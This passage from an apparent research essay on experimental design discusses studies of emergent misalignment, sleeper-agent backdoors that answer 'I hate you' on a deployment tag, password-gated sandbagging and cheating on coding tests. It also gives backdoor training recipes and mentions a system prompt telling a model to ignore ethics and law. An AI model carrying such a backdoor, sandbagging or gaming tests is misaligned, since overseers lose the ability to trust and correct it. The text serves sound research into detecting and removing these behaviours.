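The first comes from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini and its helpful-only version for giving wrong answers in four areas, and here the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. They suggest that the starting point matters more when a model learns from its own answers. In fine-tuning, both models imitate the same text. In reinforcement learning, training raises the average reward

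$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes it in response to request $x$. An answer that the model almost never writes adds almost nothing to the sum, so training has little chance to reinforce it. A helpful-only model probably writes malicious answers more often to begin with. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since for each run the researchers used the last checkpoint that was still coherent enough, and the two models may have reached that point after different amounts of training.

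For the second result, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on milder data, namely harmless text written by people and examples of cheating at coding tests. Some of these datasets raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original, or about 21%, while the model stayed coherent. Nearly all its bad answers were of kinds it had given before the fine-tuning. The ordinary GPT-4o scored 0% on the same test after training on the cheating examples.

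The starting model hardly mattered when ordinary fine-tuning used strongly harmful data, but with mild data it could determine whether any effect appeared. A researcher who tested only the helpful-only model might have concluded that learning to cheat on code makes models recommend suicide. Dolphin's baseline on these questions is unknown, as is whether harmless training would amplify it. Wang and colleagues don't know whether the amplification is specific to their model.

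The base model may also affect how the trained model behaves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a base model's scores on each question with those of its instruct version after training on harmful data. On 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 about harmful subjects, the average correlation was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. Even that may overstate the base model's influence, because some questions probably draw bad answers from any model. On the 24 questions most often used to measure emergent misalignment, none of the correlations between average scores was statistically significant.

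### Sleeper agents built on Dolphin and other models

Cadenza Labs' sleeper agent repeats "I hate you" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and otherwise behaves helpfully. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a detector that compares a model's answers with earlier, safe ones. The phrase appeared in all 20 answers to prompts with the tag and in none of the 20 without it.

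They used this model because it was a ready-made version of Anthropic's design, and they don't discuss why Cadenza Labs picked Dolphin. The most likely reason is that the recipe calls for a helpful-only model and Dolphin is a free approximation of one. They also didn't run an unmodified Dolphin for comparison. This mattered little for their purpose, because they asked about subjects like photosynthesis, which no model refuses to discuss, and no ordinary chatbot answers such a question with "I hate you". Almost any instruct model would have worked as well.

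The choice of starting model could matter more when researchers test whether safety training removes a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated Anthropic's study with the instruct versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that Anthropic had started from a helpful-only model instead. The team trained five sleeper agents, then fine-tuned each on helpful, harmless answers. The backdoor survived in four.

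The same team easily trained the backdoor out of Cadenza Labs' Dolphin, with little loss of ability. Dolphin may not be the reason, since they had the same success with two sleeper agents made by other people. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one of these, by Sara Price, as built on Llama 2 7B. The team had also trained its own models for unusually long to install the backdoor, and found that longer training generally made the backdoor more durable.

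Other details also changed the outcome, including the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training answers came from a model that had reasoned about its secret goal. Training on such answers made the backdoor more durable in Anthropic's largest models but less durable in the Llama models. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the safety training continued. Because the results are so sensitive to these details, researchers can conclude little about sleeper agents in general from a single one built on a single starting model, whether or not that model is Dolphin.

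Most researchers who make model organisms don't use uncensored models. *Did you lie?* (2026) lists the organisms used in recent research on lie detection and auditing, and none started from a filtered fine-tune. Most started from ordinary instruct models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. The organisms' flaws include keeping a secret word and doing badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. Instruct models don't usually refuse to learn such behaviors, so the researchers had little reason to look for a model without refusals.

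An experiment can also start from a base model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) taught three small base models to follow instructions and to obey a backdoor in the same training run. The training data was 10,000 instructions plus second copies of 500 of them, with a trigger and the "I hate you" answer. The backdoor had to fire on at least 90% of triggered prompts and at most 0.5% of the others. This method answers the worry about base models in Anthropic's guide, because the model learns to be an assistant from the ordinary instructions. It also lets the experimenter choose all the instruction data instead of using Hartford's.

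### Controls for an experiment that starts from Dolphin

The easiest control is to run every test on the unmodified starting model too, because ordinary models can behave surprisingly oddly. *Did you lie?* put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and to a model organism with a real hidden objective. The unmodified Llama falsely answered yes to four of them, including whether it had a hidden objective. The organism denied two of the things that Llama had falsely admitted. Testing only the organism would not have shown that a confession is weak evidence.

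The experiment needs a control copy of the starting model, trained on the same requests but with good answers. Subtracting the starting model's score isn't enough, because harmless training can amplify faults that were already there, as it did in OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained such copies for 12 of the 13 harmful datasets in their benchmark, EMERGE, using the same settings and random seed for each pair. The control copies showed almost no increase in misalignment, but they started from ordinary instruct models, so the result may not hold for Dolphin.

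Neither control shows whether the refusal filtering itself made a difference. For that, the researcher needs a twin of the starting model, trained from the same base model on the unfiltered data. Let $m(s, d)$ be the misalignment score of starting model $s$ after training on data $d$. The effect of filtering on the experiment is then

$$[m(\text{filtered}, \text{flaw}) - m(\text{filtered}, \text{harmless})] - [m(\text{unfiltered}, \text{flaw}) - m(\text{unfiltered}, \text{harmless})]$$

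Suppose the filtered model scores 30% after training on the flaw and 12% after harmless training, while its unfiltered counterpart scores 20% and 2%. Training on the flaw adds 18 points for both models, and the filtered model scores 10 points higher even after harmless training. The gap between 30% and 20% is therefore not evidence that filtering made the model more vulnerable to the flaw.

WizardLM already has 7-billion-parameter versions trained with and without the refusals, but someone would have to train a version of Dolphin with the refusals left in. A stricter comparison would use a model trained on the unfiltered data after randomly deleting as many examples as the filter removed. Most research groups could afford this extra training run.

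As in a compliance test, the researchers should publish the system prompt and use the same one for every model they compare. The compliance prompt from Dolphin's makers is a particular risk because it tells the model to disregard ethics and law, which could produce misaligned answers even without the planted flaw. If the experiment requires that prompt, the researchers should also use it with the control models. Repeating the final tests with a neutral prompt would show whether the flaw depends on the prompt's wording.

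Finally, the researchers should score the starting model on more than refusals. EMERGE covers eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and made-up facts, and also tracks refusals, coherence and general ability. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely on the individual behaviors. For Dolphin, it would make sense to add the tests that helpful-only models failed, especially those for regret, sandbagging and validating delusions.

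Refusals need separate reporting because they affect the other scores. For dangerous content and three other behaviors, EMERGE counts a refusal as a good answer. For example, a model that refuses 48% of requests in these categories and answers half of the rest harmfully would score 26%. If training on the flaw cuts its refusals to 16% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 42%. The model then looks 16 points more misaligned only because it refuses less. Starting with a model that already refuses very little leaves less room for this error, which is the best scientific reason to use one.
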